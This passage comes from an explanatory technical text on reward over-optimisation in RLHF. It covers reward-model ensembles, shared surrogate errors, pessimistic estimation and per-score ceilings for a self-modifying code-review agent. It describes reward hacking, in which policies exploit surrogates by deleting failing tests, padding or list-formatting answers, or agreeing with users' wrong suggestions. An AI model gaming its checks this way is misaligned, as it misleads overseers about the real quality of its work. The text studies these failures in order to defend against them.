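The company has to align the surrogates' scores before taking the minimum, because each surrogate's zero point is arbitrary. Otherwise one surrogate might give the minimum just because all its scores happen to be low.

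Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a setup like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data, from 46,000 instructions, and varied only the random seed. In some tests they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree. They subtracted a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation.

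In best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts, the minimum and the penalised mean led to no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. The final trusted score was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced its improvement.

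An ensemble of four or five surrogates was enough in most cases. In the code-review case, five surrogates would need about 22 hours of computation to score a day's 16,000 drafts, compared with four and a half hours for one.

### Why similar surrogates share their errors

The earlier example of the deleted tests shows how five surrogates can agree and all be wrong. The verdicts there determined only the sum of the two weights, $w_a$ for the remaining tests and $w_b$ for the original ones. With both inputs on the same scale, training never changes the difference $d = w_a - w_b$ from its starting value. The change that deletes 18 failing tests then scores

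$$w_a + 0.1\,w_b = 0.55 + 0.45\,d$$

Five surrogates that start with $d = 0.6$ all give this change a score of 0.82, while the engineer would give it 0.1 at most. The surrogates agree because they have the same starting value. If others start with $d = -0.6$, they give it 0.28, and the disagreement shows that the score is uncertain.

A reward model gets most of its starting weights from pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from general text. The proxies in Coste's experiments all came from the same pretrained model, so they differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the small part that outputs the score.

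For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times for every task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same held-out accuracy. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 drafts, their top-scoring drafts differed more than half the time.

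In one test, the policy summarised Reddit posts, and best-of-n chose the summary with the highest mean score. With an ensemble of five surrogates from different pretraining runs, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five from the same run and 85.3% for one. The summaries were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the surrogates, so it may have shared some of their errors. The ensembles also did better when judged by a language model not trained on that data, but this evaluation showed more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning.

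Even the more varied ensembles failed when all five members rewarded the same bad habits. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, it came to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained summaries for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short ones with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

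The two teams also disagree about how best to combine scores. Eisenstein's team found that the mean usually did as well as the cautious rules and that the minimum did worse. Coste's team used automatically generated labels and a single pretrained model, so its finding that ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation probably doesn't carry over to human preferences.

The 2026 results from Wang and colleagues suggest that even surrogates from different model families can miss the same flaw. Neither their Qwen surrogate nor their Llama one penalised an answer for accepting a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold models scored such answers 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Combining the two surrogates would not have helped with this flaw, but it probably would have helped with invented facts, which only the Qwen surrogate rewarded. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on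 a combined score, so this is an inference from the separate scores.

Shared errors matter more when a system selects repeatedly. In the ten-round example with the noisy judge, the agent ended up about 2 points worse. Suppose the company replaces that judge with the mean of five equally noisy ones, and some share of each judge's error variance is common to all five. The variance of the combined noise is then

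$$9\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{5}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the common share.

| Common share of the error | Variance of the combined noise | True change after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | +5.0 |
| 50% | 5.4 | −0.1 |
| 90% | 8.3 | −1.8 |

When the judges share half their error, increasing the ensemble from five judges to 100 raises the result only to +0.6. A company would do better to use surrogates that make different mistakes, for example by building them on models from different developers.

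### The lowest score the verdicts allow

*Pessimistic estimation* replaces disagreement with an explicit margin of error. Suppose the company has an estimate $r(x)$ for every change and a margin $w(x)$ such that, with high probability, every trusted score $T(x)$ is within $w(x)$ of its estimate. The company picks the change $\hat{x}$ with the highest value of $r(x) - w(x)$. For any other change $x^*$,

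$$T(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; r(\hat{x}) - w(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; r(x^*) - w(x^*) \;\ge\; T(x^*) - 2\,w(x^*)$$

The outer steps use the margins of error, and the middle step holds because $\hat{x}$ has the highest cautious score. The possible loss depends only on how well the data covers $x^*$. If the company took the change with the highest estimate instead, the loss could also include the error on that change, which selection tends to make large.

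Suppose the surrogate estimates the value of a routine change at 2, with a margin of 0.3, and that of a new testing framework at 3, with a margin of 6. Subtracting the margins gives cautious scores of 1.7 and −3, so the company takes the routine change. It can be sure that this choice is at most 0.6 worse than any other change with a margin of 0.3 or less. But if the framework's true value is 8, the company rejects a much better change, and the bound for that comparison is too loose to be useful.

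Under the *coverage condition*, the method competes only with alternatives that the data covers well. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. In that setting, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data has enough coverage.

Pessimism works well in the example of the deleted tests. If neither weight can be negative, the lowest score consistent with the verdicts for deleting 18 failing tests is 0.1, which is the highest score the engineer would give. This is easy to calculate because the surrogate has only two weights. Nobody can list all the large neural networks that fit a set of verdicts, so in practice developers use an ensemble as a small sample of them, which brings back the problem of shared errors.

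### A ceiling for each score

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed another kind of limit in 2023, for rewards made up of several scores. Suppose the company has separate surrogates for speed, clarity and safety. Under a fixed weighted sum, the agent can keep raising its clarity score long after clearer-looking comments have stopped making the code easier to read. Their method finds a *proxy point* for each score, the value beyond which a higher score no longer indicates better work. It then looks for a policy that reaches those values while staying close to the starting one:

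$$\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \text{ for each score } i$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th score and $\theta_i$ its proxy point. The usual way to solve such a problem is *Lagrangian relaxation*, which gives each score an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the average score is below its target and falls once the score passes it, so the agent stops gaining from further increases.

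*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found the proxy point by training policies to maximise a single reward model without a KL penalty and comparing the reward model's scores with a gold model's. It did this over several runs and chose the most conservative point. A company would need verdicts from its engineer at this stage, so the ceiling reduces the number of verdicts needed only if it stays valid for a long time.

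It might not, for three reasons. The clarity score at which extra clarity stops helping may depend on how fast and safe the code already is. A proxy point found for one version of the agent may be too high for a later version that has learned a new trick. The constraint also applies only to the average, so a policy could meet a target of 7 by scoring 4 on half its changes and 10 on the other half.

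### From one round of training to a changing agent

Most of this evidence comes from a single round of training. Coste's and Eisenstein's teams kept their reward models fixed while they optimised one policy. Coste's team leaves open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model. Carey trained each quantilizer once, on fixed demonstrations. Wang's team varied the KL penalty in training runs where the policy could not edit its own tools or instructions.

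Sarr's toy world is a little closer to a self-modifying system, since its judge and policy both kept changing. Averaging several judges helped somewhat there, but hardly improved their ranking of outputs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine did rewrite itself, and it used cautious scoring. It chose between evaluators using the lower estimate of their accuracy, but did not apply such an estimate to the agents' individual changes.

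Caution could also block more good changes as an agent modifies itself, because its later versions will propose more changes unlike anything in the surrogate's training data. If the surrogate's uncertainty estimates rise for these changes, it will score most of them low, including good ones. The company can then accept slower progress or send the blocked changes to the engineer, whose time is already scarce.
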